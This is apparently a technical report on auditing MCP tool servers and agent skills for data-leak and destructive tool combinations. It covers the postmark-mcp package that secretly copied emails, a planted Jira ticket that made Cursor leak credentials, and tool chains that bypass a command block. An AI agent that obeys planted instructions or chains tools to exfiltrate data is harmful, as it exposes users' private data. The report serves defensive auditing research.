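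One question in the April charter is whether MCP should have runtime annotations, which could change from one call to the next. SEP-1862, also a draft at the time, would add a check before a call, and SEP-1913 would use that check to supply labels. The host could then learn that a particular query deletes rows, but it would still be relying on the server for that information.

Reading the code doesn't fully solve the problem either. When a network address isn't fixed in the code, DCIChecker replaces it with a placeholder, so it can detect that a tool sends data but not where. The destination may depend on an input the model chooses or a setting the user fills in. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour depends on conditions that exist only when the tool runs.

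### Deliberate deception: postmark-mcp

In September 2025 researchers found a tool server that stole its users' email. The npm package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. According to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, its publisher had copied the code of a legitimate project on GitHub and added a single line that sent the publisher a hidden copy of every email.

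The publisher added the line in version 1.0.16, released on 17 September. Koi Security, the firm that discovered the theft, reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. Postmark said that it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its MCP server on npm. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, appeared on 26 September.

The extent of the harm is uncertain. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports more than 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm, but a download doesn't mean that anyone used the package to send email. Koi Security estimated from download figures that 3,000 to 15,000 emails may have been exposed, though Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* notes that the real number is unknown and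 may be lower. The emails could have included password resets and invoices.

Most of the usual checks would have missed the change. Accurate annotations for the email tool would have been the same before and after it, since the tool was never read-only and always reached the outside world. A user who approved each email would have seen the recipient and text the model supplied, but not the extra recipient the server added afterwards. A firewall that let the server contact only Postmark would probably have let the hidden copy through, because it was part of an ordinary email.

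Comparing the new version's code with its description could have caught the hidden copy, because the description didn't mention it. Shi and colleagues call this kind of behavior an undeclared data leak. The same comparison on any earlier version would have found nothing wrong.

### Why approval at installation does not cover later versions

A user who installs a local server approves only the command that starts it. If the command names a package but no version, the package manager may fetch a newer release the next time the server starts. The command hasn't changed, so the host has no reason to prompt for approval again. Someone who had reviewed version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp could have run version 1.0.16 without approving the update.

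Removing a bad version from the registry doesn't fix copies that are already installed. Expert Insights reported that existing installations of postmark-mcp remained compromised after the package was removed from npm, and advised users to uninstall it, replace exposed credentials and check their email logs.

A host could save each tool's name, schema, description and annotations when the user approves a server, and ask for approval again if any of them changes. This would reveal a new tool for deleting records or a rewritten description, but not a change confined to the code. The harmful line in postmark-mcp changed what happened after a call, so the information the tool gave the host and the model could be the same in both versions.

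Pinning the version of a local package keeps the reviewed code in place, as long as its dependencies are pinned too. The user then has to review and accept each update, including security fixes. Updates from honest developers need the same review, because a developer who adds a feature may forget to update the description.

A user of a remote server has no package to pin to a known version, and the version number that the server reports is as unverified as its name. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a server notify hosts when its list of tools changes, and the notice reaches only hosts that have subscribed to it. The specification has no such notice for changes to the code behind a tool. The list of tools can also depend on the caller's credentials, so an auditor using a test account may see different tools from the ones the company's employees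 see.

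## What can a static audit of tool configurations establish?

Before a server is connected to an agent, an auditor can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. A static audit requires the least effort. It examines configurations, tool descriptions or source code without observing the tools as they run. These materials support different conclusions.

| Material | What it can prove | What it can only suggest | What it can't show |
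|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | Which servers this file makes the host start or contact, and whether the launch command pins a version | What a server can do, judging by its name and settings | What a token permits, which tools the server offers, what other configuration files contain |
| Tool descriptions | The names, inputs and text that the server supplied at that moment | Whether a tool reads private data or sends anything out | The code, the tools that other users see, later changes |
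| Source code | That the code contains a particular network request, file change or command | Whether an outsider could exploit it | Code on a remote server, inputs and addresses supplied at run time, later versions |

### The configuration file

A local server's entry contains the launch command, its arguments and any environment variables, while a remote server's entry contains a web address and any headers the host should send. An auditor can tell from these entries whether they contain a plain-text token or whether the server starts in read-only mode.

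In the earlier three-server example, the file would list the three servers and the credentials for two of them. It wouldn't show that the token covers 40 repositories or that the database account can change 60 tables. A token's text doesn't usually reveal its permissions, so the auditor has to look them up with the service that issued it.

An agent's configuration is also rarely in one file. Settings can come from the whole machine, the user's home folder, the current project and installed extensions. Agent Scan, a scanner from the security company Snyk, doesn't yet cover all of these. According to the copy of Snyk's documentation in TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*, it misses servers in Claude Desktop's extensions, finds Gemini CLI's servers only in the user's own settings, and finds none of the coding agent Amp's servers. A clean result for one of these agents may mean only that the scanner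 didn't read the file where its servers are configured.

### Tool descriptions

An auditor normally gets tool descriptions by starting the server and requesting its tool list. If the server won't start, its source code may contain the same information. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 100 popular MCP repositories. The 35 servers that started listed 539 tools, all with descriptions. The source code of another 36 repositories yielded 588 tools, but only 377 had descriptions. The other 29 repositories yielded no tool list.

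Reading the source code also fails if a server generates its list of tools when it runs. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 1,856 tools from 100 servers but left out servers that do this.

Tan and colleagues assigned capabilities to the 1,127 tools they found, based mostly on the tools' names, descriptions and input schemas. They classed 886 tools (78.6%) as having at least one security-sensitive capability, so a warning based on that label alone doesn't help much in choosing between tools. Network access was the most common of these capabilities, with 500 tools, while 62 tools could run commands or start processes.

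### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs (2025), by then Snyk's research division, proposed toxic flow analysis that July as a way to find dangerous combinations of tools. Its scanner collects the tools available to an agent and labels each one by how trustworthy its output is, how sensitive its data is, and whether it can send data out. It then builds a graph of the possible sequences of tool calls, and finds and scores those that would break security. The method can also use records of what agents did in production, so it isn't purely static.

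Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two kinds of toxic flow. A data leak flow is the lethal trifecta, with a "public sink" as the outbound channel. A destructive flow needs only a source of untrusted content and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a file or sending money. If U, P, S and D are the sets of tools with these four labels (untrusted, private, sink and destructive), the conditions are:

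Data leak flow: U ≠ ∅ and P ≠ ∅ and S ≠ ∅

Destructive flow: U ≠ ∅ and D ≠ ∅

One tool can belong to several sets. The destructive flow covers the pair behind Willison's objection to Meta's rule.

Invariant Labs argues that securing an agent requires considering every combination of its tools. The eight tools in the three-server example have 2⁸ = 256 subsets, but under these definitions a scanner only has to check whether each defined set is empty. Five of the eight tools take in untrusted content, and combining each of them with the 16 pairs found earlier gives 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 possible leak flows, including those that use one tool for two purposes.

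A scan of tool descriptions can report flows that the credentials block. Suppose the engineer limits the code server's token to read access and disconnects the web server, so that no remaining tool can send data out. If the code server still listed every tool, as GitHub's does with a fine-grained token, the scanner would find two public sinks and report 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 leak flows, all false alarms.

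Wrong labels can also hide a flow. AI classifiers assign the labels, according to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025). A classifier that reads only a tool's description could easily miss an outbound channel like the PDF converter's. In the test by Shi and colleagues, Agent Scan missed most of the real mismatches.

A static audit also needs a complete list of tools. In August 2025 Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs showed that a planted ticket in the issue tracker Jira could make the coding tool Cursor leak credentials. The ticket came through a tool server, but the attack also relied on Cursor's built-in tools. Snyk Labs acknowledge that the scanner would have missed the attack because it covered only servers that users had installed. Snyk then added an option to include Cursor's built-in tools.

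### Agent Scan today

Snyk now publishes the scanner as Agent Scan. It finds agents' configuration files, connects to the servers listed in them, retrieves the tool descriptions, and checks them both locally and through Snyk's online service. The scan therefore sends tool names and descriptions outside the company running it, which could matter if an internal server's descriptions mention confidential systems.

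Agent Scan has to start a local server to read its descriptions, and Snyk warns that this executes whatever command is in the configuration. A malicious server could therefore do harm before the scanner reads any descriptions. By default, Agent Scan shows each command and asks for approval before running it. An automated scan starts local servers only if someone has set an option to skip approval. Snyk recommends using a container, virtual machine or disposable environment for third-party configurations.

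According to the newer documentation that TypingMind reproduces, Agent Scan also contacts remote servers, using the headers in the configuration. Those headers often contain access tokens, so a remote server's operator may receive a working credential before the auditor has decided whether to trust the server. An auditor can reduce both risks by reading the configuration file and the package's source code before running the scan.

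Under the issue codes that Invariant Labs documented, the scanner warns when a tool's description changes, but not when only its code changes, as happened in postmark-mcp. If a user has whitelisted a tool, the scanner shows it in green even when it detects a problem.

Version 0.5 of Agent Scan explicitly looked for toxic flows. Since version 0.6, it has reported scored risk indicators, such as exposure to untrusted or private data and destructive capabilities. Snyk's description of the tool no longer mentions toxic flows. Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security* likewise describes building an inventory and assessing each component for risk. A user who wants to check a session for the lethal trifecta may therefore have to combine the indicators by hand.

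### Source code

Source code is better evidence than a description because it determines what the tool does. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) introduces MCP-BiFlow, a program that traces data through a server's code without running it. It follows the inputs of a tool call to sensitive operations, such as commands, file access and database queries. It also traces backwards from the results the model will read, to check whether outside content reaches them.

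A scanner first has to find where each tool's code begins, which is difficult because servers declare tools in many different ways. Hou and colleagues examined 100 servers in Python and 100 in JavaScript or TypeScript. Only 54 of the Python servers and 30 of the others mainly declared tools in the most direct way. Without the step that handles the other ways, the scanner MCP-BiFlow found only 287 of 424 confirmed problems in a set of reviewed results.

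MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities in MCP servers. CodeQL found 1, Semgrep 8, Snyk Code 10, and MCPScan (a different program from Invariant Labs' scanner) 11. The test included only vulnerable code, so it doesn't measure how often the programs raise false alarms.

The researchers then scanned 15,452 repositories, and the program flagged 549 groups of suspicious paths across 424 servers. In a first manual review, they judged 278 of these worth reporting and left 55 undecided. In a stricter final review, they confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers and rejected the other 431 cases. The most common reason for rejection in the first review, with 122 cases, was that the user's input didn't control where a request went. Hou and colleagues designed the search to miss as little as possible and then applied a conservative standard for disclosure, so the confirmed share of about 21%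 doesn't measure precision. It does show that much of the work remains for a human reviewer.

Of the 118 confirmed paths, 111 could lead to code execution. One was in a server described as a text editor. Its viewing tool ran a shell command when asked to view a directory, and checked the directory path too weakly to prevent misuse. An auditor who relied on the description would have recorded file access but missed the shell command.

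MCP-BiFlow assumes that developers are honest and looks for their mistakes. A tool that can email any file to any address contains no such mistake if its developer intended it to do so. The GitHub leak didn't depend on a flaw in the server's code either. A permissions audit therefore has to look for bugs and also record what correct code allows.

A static audit also can't detect some behaviour. Hou and colleagues note that their analysis can be incomplete when a server generates its handlers at run time. A remote server's operator can keep the code private, and even if they publish it, the user can't check that the server runs that version. For a local server, the auditor should read the package that the launch command installs, not just the repository it seems to come from. In the postmark-mcp case, the legitimate project on GitHub didn't contain the line of code used to steal email.

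### Keyword matching in mcp-sec-audit

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a simpler scanner called mcp-sec-audit. It searches Python code and tool descriptions for words and function names that suggest a capability, such as the name of a function that starts another program. It then combines the capabilities it finds into a risk score, giving more weight to the more severe ones. The scanner can also analyze a server dynamically by starting it in a container, sending test inputs to its tools, and recording the files, programs and connections it uses.

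mcp-sec-audit flagged 367 of the 491 samples (74.7%) in MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks through tool descriptions on 45 real servers. The paper also reports a 100% detection rate, but that rate excludes the other 124 samples, whose metadata had no explicit indicators of a capability. A keyword scanner is likely to miss such cases, so 74.7% is the more informative figure.

The scanner rated 92.3% of MCPTox, a collection of attacks, as low risk and 7.7% as medium. Huang and colleagues suggest using the scanner to block software changes that it rates as critical, but nothing they tested received that rating.

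Static scanning of nine deliberately vulnerable servers flagged both Python servers and none of the seven JavaScript ones, because the scanner can't yet analyze JavaScript. Dynamic analysis flagged all nine, which shows the value of a method that doesn't depend on the programming language. "Flagged" means that the scanner detected a risky capability, not that it identified the flaw.

None of the three experiments included a harmless server, so they give no false-alarm rate. A scanner that flagged everything would also have scored nine out of nine. The dynamic scores suggest that false alarms are a real concern, since five of the seven JavaScript servers got exactly the same score, 60.7, although their flaws were as different as outdated packages, a deceptive name and planted instructions. The score may well reflect what almost any JavaScript server does in that container, such as loading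 files and starting processes.

The scanner's output is more useful as an inventory of capabilities than as a list of problems. In one scenario in the paper, it rates a server that reads financial reports as high risk because it can read files, and recommends restricting which folder it can reach. That is sensible because it limits the damage if something goes wrong, but reading files is the server's job, so the alert isn't evidence that anything is wrong.

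### Planted markers in MCP-SandboxScan

SandScope, a system by Tan and colleagues, looks for more specific evidence. It puts unique marker values into environment variables, files and tool inputs, runs the server, and searches for those markers in the text the model would receive. If a tool's result contains the marker from an environment variable, that proves the tool can expose that variable.

In a test on 30 programs with known behaviour, SandScope flagged 16 of the 18 that should have triggered a finding and none of the 12 harmless programs. With so few harmless programs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 22% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Both programs it missed contacted an outside server without leaving any sign of this in their output.

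Running real servers was much harder. Of the 100 repositories, SandScope could prepare 91 for testing and completed a basic scan of 35. Of the other 56, 19 couldn't be built, 31 failed to start, and 6 failed or timed out during calls. SandScope completed the scan for 28 of the 42 dedicated tool servers, but only 7 of the 49 projects that were merely related to MCP. The servers that ran may not be typical, because servers that need a company's credentials to start are less likely to run in a test and more likely to have sensitive permissions.

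In a second round with more calls, 33 of the 35 ran again, and SandScope observed 60 flows from a marker to the model in 12 of them. Tan and colleagues don't count these flows as vulnerabilities. One tool returned the value of an environment variable, which could have been a password in real use. A code-repository tool merely repeated part of its own input in an error message.

SandScope can miss flows that exist. It recognizes a marker after a few simple kinds of encoding, but not after encryption, compression or summarizing. It sends minimal inputs, so a tool that needs a login or realistic data may fail before it reads anything private. To avoid doing damage, it also skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest actions such as writing, deleting or running commands, although these are among the tools an auditor most needs to understand.

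SandScope also searches for markers only in what the model would see. postmark-mcp sent its hidden copy of the email straight to the publisher, so the tool's result could have contained no markers even though the email was stolen. SandScope records some network activity separately, but it doesn't monitor all traffic.

Tan and colleagues compared this network evidence with what the tools' metadata suggested for the 33 servers:

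| Metadata suggests outside communication | Network evidence observed | No network evidence observed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 14 |
| No | 4 | 10 |

An auditor using only the metadata would have missed four of the nine servers that showed network evidence in the test run. One of the four, a desktop configuration server, tried to connect to an outside host although the classifier had found no sign of network access in its metadata. The test run alone would have given the auditor no network evidence for 14 of the 19 servers whose metadata suggested outside communication, possibly because those servers did not receive the inputs or credentials they needed to connect. The two methods are therefore best used together, but the ten servers with neither kind of evidence could still communicate under other conditions.

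### Which audit questions need which method?

Reading a tool and running it both provide evidence about particular code, inputs and credentials, but neither can guarantee what will happen with a later version or an untried input. To guarantee that an unwanted action won't happen, something outside the tool must block it, such as database permissions that prevent a read-only account from deleting a table. In the table below, "only by running" includes live checks of a server or its credentials.

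| Audit question | How to answer it | What to check or enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Which servers will the host connect to? | Statically | Configuration files for the machine, user, project and extensions |
| Can the server update itself without a new approval? | Statically | Whether the launch command pins a version, and whether the package pins its dependencies |
| Can the model enter any recipient or address? | Statically | The tool's input schema, and any checks in its code |
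| Do the connected tools form a possible toxic flow? | Statically, if the labels are accurate | All servers together, including the host's built-in tools |
| Does the code contain a network request that the description omits? | Statically, if the code is available | The installed package and its dependencies |
| Which tools does the server offer to this user? | Only by running | The list returned for that user's credential |
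| What does the credential currently permit? | Only by running | Its permissions at the issuing service, or harmless test calls |
| Which addresses does the tool contact in a typical task? | Only by running | Network traffic from a sandbox with realistic inputs |
| Does the tool return a planted marker in this test? | Only by running | The full result; a negative answer covers only the calls made |
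| Can private data ever reach an unapproved address? | Only by enforcement | Network limits, plus limits on what approved services can forward or publish |
| Can a future call delete a production record? | Only by enforcement | A database account without permission to delete |
| Can a remote operator misuse private data? | Only by enforcement | Keeping that data from reaching the operator's server |

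## How often do individually acceptable tools form a risky set?

An auditor can approve every server in a session and still miss a risk that exists only when the servers are connected. In the 1980s, computer scientists studying systems that handle classified information proved that this can happen. How often it happens with agents' tools is a newer question, and the answer depends heavily on what a study counts.

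### Why approving each part is not enough

Noninterference, one security property from that earlier work, means that removing every input from users with secret clearance would not change the outputs other users see. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that two systems can each have this property and lose it when connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) explains that this happens because a user may be able to combine information from two components and learn something that neither reveals alone.

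How the parts are connected also matters. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that connecting components without feedback preserves noninterference. An agent session has a lot of feedback, because the model reads each tool's result before it chooses the inputs to the next call.

Some security properties hold for any combination of systems that each have them. McCullough proposed one, called restrictiveness, as a replacement for noninterference, and Mantel (2002) lists others in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*. Lack of write access is a simple example for tool servers, since an agent can't write if none of its tools can. But an agent may be able to leak private data by using two servers together, even if neither can leak it alone.

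Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a version of this for AI agents. A set of capabilities is safe if an agent that starts with it can never reach a forbidden capability. The closure of a set, written cl, is everything the agent can reach from it. Spera's example has two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, and one rule, which is that having both gives the agent the forbidden capability f:

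cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

The two capabilities are unsafe only in combination. This can happen only if some rule has at least two conditions. If every rule had only one, the agent couldn't reach anything with both capabilities that it couldn't already reach with one of them.

Spera, who has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that the phenomenon is not mathematically new. The paper also reports that 42.6% of 900 tool-use sequences from public benchmarks contained a step that depended on several earlier capabilities at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure shows such dependencies are common but not that they are dangerous.

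Another of the paper's claims seems to be wrong. Spera states that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, and so probably very slow in the worst case. A set is minimally unsafe if it is unsafe but removing any one member makes it safe. The paper's own closure algorithm can check this quickly, with one run on the whole set and one more for each member left out. Listing every minimal unsafe set could still take very long, but a host only needs to check the set it has.

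### SkillReact's pairs of agent skills

The proof shows that risky combinations can exist, but not how common they are. *When Safe Skills Collide* measures their frequency with a system called SkillReact. The paper studies agent skills, which are installable bundles of instructions and code, rather than MCP servers. In both cases, an agent can use everything installed in a session, so the results are relevant to MCP servers, but the percentages may not carry over.

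The researchers tried to download all 5,128 entries they had found in ClawHub, a public registry of skills, and obtained 1,520. Faults in their download program caused many of the failures they recorded, but they recorded only 286, so they can't show that the missing skills resemble the ones they studied.

SkillReact gives each skill up to eight capability labels, such as reading files, contacting the network or starting programs. It then checks the labels against ten forbidden combinations. Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched a forbidden combination alone and 651 passed. The 651 form this many pairs:

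651 × 650 ÷ 2 = 211,575

In 47,075 of these pairs (22.25%), the two skills together had a forbidden combination of capabilities that neither had alone. The most common combination, reading files and contacting the network, appeared in 71.6% of the flagged pairs. Both capabilities are useful and widespread. Of all the skills in the collection, 70.5% were labeled for outbound network access and 45.6% for reading files.

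The study excludes the 869 skills that failed alone, so its percentages apply only to pairs in which both skills passed. Those pairs make up only 18% of the about 1.15 million possible pairs among all 1,520 skills. In the other 82%, at least one skill had a forbidden combination on its own, according to the labels.

### From 22.25% to an estimated 4.05%

Many of the flagged pairs were false alarms. To estimate how many, the researchers sampled 20 pairs for each forbidden combination, 200 in all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judged each pair, and a person made the final decision. A pair counted as valid if both capabilities were real and the risk was plausible, even if no harm had been demonstrated.

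| Forbidden combination | Capabilities | Flagged pairs | Valid matches out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Read files, contact the network | 33,708 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | Read environment variables, contact the network | 17,808 | 5 |
| Credential theft | Access credentials, contact the network | 13,568 | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | Access credentials, read files, contact the network | 6,996 | 5 |
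| System reconnaissance | Read system information, contact the network | 2,968 | 3 |
| Privilege escalation | Read environment variables, start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
| Persistent backdoor | Write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | Contact the network, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Access credentials, contact the network, start programs | 779 | 2 |
| Reverse shell | Accept incoming connections, start programs | 56 | 1 |

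The pairs in the table add up to 78,878, well above 47,075, because one pair can match several combinations. Every pair that matches the lethal trifecta, for example, also matches data exfiltration and credential theft. (The trifecta here leaves out untrusted content.)

If each combination counts in proportion to its number of matches, 18.2% of the matches are valid, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. This is the study's main result. It concerns matches, however, and a user would want to know about pairs. The researchers offer two figures for those:

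Valid matches: 0.182 × 78,878 ≈ 14,356

Most pairs that could be risky: 14,356 ÷ 211,575 ≈ 6.78%

Projected share of risky pairs: 0.182 × 22.25% ≈ 4.05%, or about 8,567 pairs

Every risky pair has at least one valid match, so risky pairs can't outnumber valid matches, which caps them at 6.78%. They would reach the cap only if each valid match belonged to a different pair. The cap is also an estimate because it depends on the 18.2%, and the ends of the confidence interval put it at about 4.2% and 10.2%.

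The 4.05% projection requires what the researchers call co-validation, meaning that either all of a pair's matches are valid or none are. It also requires risky pairs to have about as many matches, on average, as the other flagged pairs. For example, if one pair has three valid matches and another has a single false alarm, 75% of the matches are valid but only 50% of the pairs are risky. The researchers recognize that real risks may cluster in pairs with several matches, which would put the true share below 4.05%. The share could instead be higher if some pairs have both valid matches and false alarms.

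The estimate also depends heavily on very few of the auditor's decisions. Data exfiltration accounts for 42.7% of all matches, and the auditor found 2 of the 20 matches sampled from that category valid. If the auditor had accepted two more, the overall validity would have risen from 18.2% to about 22.5%, and the projection from 4.05% to about 5%.

Even if only a few percent of pairs are risky, someone who installs many skills can face a lot of risk. Ten skills form 45 pairs, so ten drawn at random from the 651 would contain about 1.8 risky pairs on average at the projected rate. Many such sets could still contain none, because the same few skills may account for most of the risky pairs. The study also covered only pairs, which excludes combinations that need a capability from each of three skills.

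### Noisy labels and one auditor

SkillReact assigns capability labels to each skill by searching its code and documentation for fixed text patterns. The phrase "no API keys needed" in a skill's documentation could therefore cause the skill to be labeled as accessing credentials. In the flagged pairs, about 9% of the text that triggered a label was close to a word such as "no" or "not".

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label 50 skills separately and compared the results using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa averaged 0.169 across the eight capabilities. It was 0.03 for reading files and 0.50 for outbound network access. The network label matters most, because removing it reduces the share of flagged pairs by 92%.

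The audit corrects for false labels in flagged pairs, but not for other errors. The auditor checked none of the 164,500 pairs that SkillReact had passed, so the study can't show how many risky pairs SkillReact missed. A false label can also make a harmless skill fail the individual check, which removes all its pairs from the count. The researchers call 22.25% a ceiling, but that holds only if the search missed no capabilities.

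The auditor saw both models' judgments before deciding. The two models agreed on 159 of the 200 matches, and the auditor accepted their judgment on all 159. The models may have been right every time, or their agreement may have influenced the auditor. The researchers recommend having a second person judge the same matches without seeing the models' answers, which could help settle this.

### Whether models act on a risky combination

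The researchers also asked models to download and run an unknown program, a plainly harmful request. The prompt included the text of two skills that together had the necessary capabilities. In nine trials per model, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued commands for the whole task every time and Sonnet 4.6 always refused. Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in the other.

They then kept the request the same and varied the skills, using six models from other companies. These models agreed to the request in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, in 12 with an unrelated pair, and in 11 with the flagged pair. The flagged pair didn't make them more likely to agree. A model's own tendency to agree seems to have mattered much more than which skills it had.

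Risky combinations may still matter, because neither test could measure the main effect of adding a skill or a tool, which is to make a new action possible. The Claude models had a command line in every trial, whatever skills were in the prompt. The six other models had no working tools and could only answer in text.

The harmful request also came directly from the user, and the researchers ran only a few trials with prompt injection. None of the 27 trials in one batch led to a harmful tool call, nor did any of 17 trials with instructions planted in a file. These results are encouraging but weak, since an attack that succeeds 10% of the time would still fail in all 27 trials about 6% of the time.

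How a model responds to an openly harmful request may also poorly predict how it responds to planted text. Each step in the GitHub demonstration was normal for a coding agent, so a model that reliably refuses to run unknown programs might still have taken every step.

### Capabilities across 1,360 tool servers

*Parasites in the Toolchain* counts MCP tools that could contribute to a leak. The researchers collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two public directories and a list on GitHub. They included only servers that a single standard command could install and start.

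The researchers sorted the tools into three classes that match the parts of the lethal trifecta: external ingestion (untrusted content), private access (private data) and network access (an outbound channel). A language model labeled each tool based on its description and input schema, along with those of the server's other tools. Three reviewers then checked the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. At this stage, 5,666 tools appeared to have at least one of the capabilities.

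The researchers next ran the tools through a real host application, using artificial private data where they could. A tool kept its label only if the records showed it had done what the label described. The three reviewers also checked these results, and their agreement was substantial (0.72 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for more than two people). The manual work for both stages took 214 hours.

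This left 1,062 confirmed tools, or 8.7% of the total:

| Class | Confirmed tools | Servers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| External ingestion | 487 | 128 |
| Private access | 406 | 155 |
| Network access | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

The three classes add up to more than 1,062 because 19 tools belong to more than one. The paper reports 370 servers (27.2%) with at least one confirmed tool, although its detailed breakdown adds up to 368.

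These counts are probably too low. About 30% of the servers needed an account or token that the researchers couldn't easily get, and others needed a database or desktop program that was hard to set up. The researchers couldn't confirm tools they couldn't run, and as in SandScope's tests, the missing servers may be among the most sensitive. The drop from 5,666 tools to 1,062 therefore doesn't mean that the other 4,604 are harmless.

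Only 2 of the 1,360 servers (0.15%) had all three capabilities, but the chance of having all three rises quickly as a user adds servers. Based on the paper's breakdown of servers by capability, the chance would be about 1.1% for a user with three servers chosen at random from this collection, 4.4% with five and 21% with ten. These estimates count only confirmed tools and leave out any built into the host.

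Real users don't choose servers at random and may well choose ones that complement each other. The researchers confirmed a private access tool in 29.1% of development and testing servers, an external ingestion tool in 27.8% of social media servers, and a network access tool in 37.0% of communication and email servers. Someone who picked one server at random from each of these categories would have at least a 3% chance of getting all three capabilities, nearly three times the chance with three servers picked at random from the whole collection.

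### Tool chains within one server

A server can also be unsafe because of how its own tools work together. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SCAN-MCP, a program built to find such cases. The researchers started with 17,972 project records collected between April and July 2025. After removing duplicates and projects without working links or tools, they had 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools.

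SCAN-MCP first finds the code behind each tool. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, a language model then judges whether the first could enable the second's action, for example by producing a file or database record that the second would use. Fixed rules keep only chains of up to four tools that start with untrusted input and end in an operation that could affect the server or expose data. Finally, a model writes a report for each remaining chain, with a draft test and a predicted effect that an analyst could observe.

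Of the program's 27,123 reports, 18,701 concerned a single tool and 8,422 (31%) concerned a chain. The 31% is a share of reports, not the share of servers or tools that have a dangerous chain. Some reports are near-duplicates, and grouping similar ones reduced the number of chain reports to 6,848.

Better evidence comes from a random sample of 100 servers, chosen to reflect the mix of sources and programming languages. SCAN-MCP produced 150 reports for these servers, and analysts tested each one by hand in an isolated virtual machine. They confirmed a report only if they saw the predicted effect, which they did for 105 of the 130 single-tool reports and 19 of the 20 chain reports.

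The researchers also ran the last tool in each of the 19 confirmed chains alone, from the same starting state, to check that the chain was necessary. The last tool alone never produced the chain's effect. In one case, a server's tool blocked dangerous commands, but another tool on the same server could create files that bypassed the block. In another, a browser tool could pass a local file to a website after other tools had opened the site and selected its upload control. The browser server's developer first considered the problem out of scope, but fixed it about two weeks later.

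The 19 confirmed chains came from 9 of the 100 servers. This 9% is probably the study's most useful figure for estimating how common the problem is, but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 16%. The true share may also be higher than 9% because SCAN-MCP's filters discard some real chains. With the filters off, the researchers confirmed 27 chains in the same sample, but they had to check 96 chain reports to find them.

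The high confirmation rate may not apply to the largest servers. Those with at least 50 tools produced 31% of the chain reports in the full collection but none of the 20 in the sample. SCAN-MCP also leaves out chains that cross between servers, so it wouldn't find a leak that needed a database server and a separate web server.

### Why the percentages differ

The studies' percentages range from 0.15% to 31%, mostly because they are shares of different things.

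| Source | What it counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Safe Skills Collide* | Pairs that become risky together | 211,575 pairs of skills that pass alone | 22.25% flagged, about 4.05% projected to be risky |
| *Parasites in the Toolchain* | Servers with all three confirmed capabilities | 1,360 servers | 2 servers (0.15%) |
| Zha and colleagues, full collection | Reports that involve a chain of tools | 27,123 reports | 8,422 reports (31%) |
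| Zha and colleagues, sample | Servers with a confirmed chain | 100 servers | 9 servers (9%) |

The 0.15% and the 9% are both shares of servers, but the requirements for being counted differ. A server counted towards the 0.15% only if its tools were shown to be able to take in outside text, read private data and send data out. A server could count towards the 9% if two of its tools together ran a forbidden command, even without access to private data. Many of the tool chains behind the 9% also depend on a mistake in the server's code that its developer could fix. The pairs of skills in SkillReact and the three capabilities in *Parasites in the Toolchain* don't depend on such a mistake.

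These figures don't measure the share of users who have a risky set, because each study gives a rarely used project the same weight as a popular one. SkillReact looked up 62 skills that would form a forbidden combination with one popular note-taking skill, and only 5 had 50 or more installs. Most of those pairs may never have been installed together. The figures could also understate the share of users affected, because a single risky pair of very popular servers could affect more people than thousands of obscure pairs.

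### Configurations that people have written

A better estimate would start with the sets of servers that people connect. Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) make a first attempt possible with the dataset in *MCP-Eco*. They searched public code repositories for MCP configuration files and extracted 9,200 declarations, each telling a host to use a particular server. They matched 5,975 of these to known server projects, giving 5,138 distinct repository-server pairs. The data is a snapshot from June 2026.

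The dataset also contains 284,845 tool records, many with descriptions and input schemas. A researcher could group the declarations by configuration file, label each server's tools by capability, and count the files whose servers together have a dangerous combination. Comparing the result with random sets of servers of the same size would show whether people tend to choose riskier combinations. Tounoussi and colleagues leave the question of which servers appear together to future research.

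About 35% of the declarations don't match a known server, which would be a problem for such a study because a set with a missing server can look safer than it is. If each declaration had an independent 65% chance of a match, only about 27% of files with three servers would have all three matched. The researchers also haven't yet measured how often their matches are correct.

Public repositories are also an unusual sample, because many people keep their configuration in a home folder or a private company repository. Those files are more likely to include servers for email, customer records and internal databases. Declaring a server in a configuration file also doesn't prove that anyone ran it.

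## Which controls reduce the damage, and at what cost?

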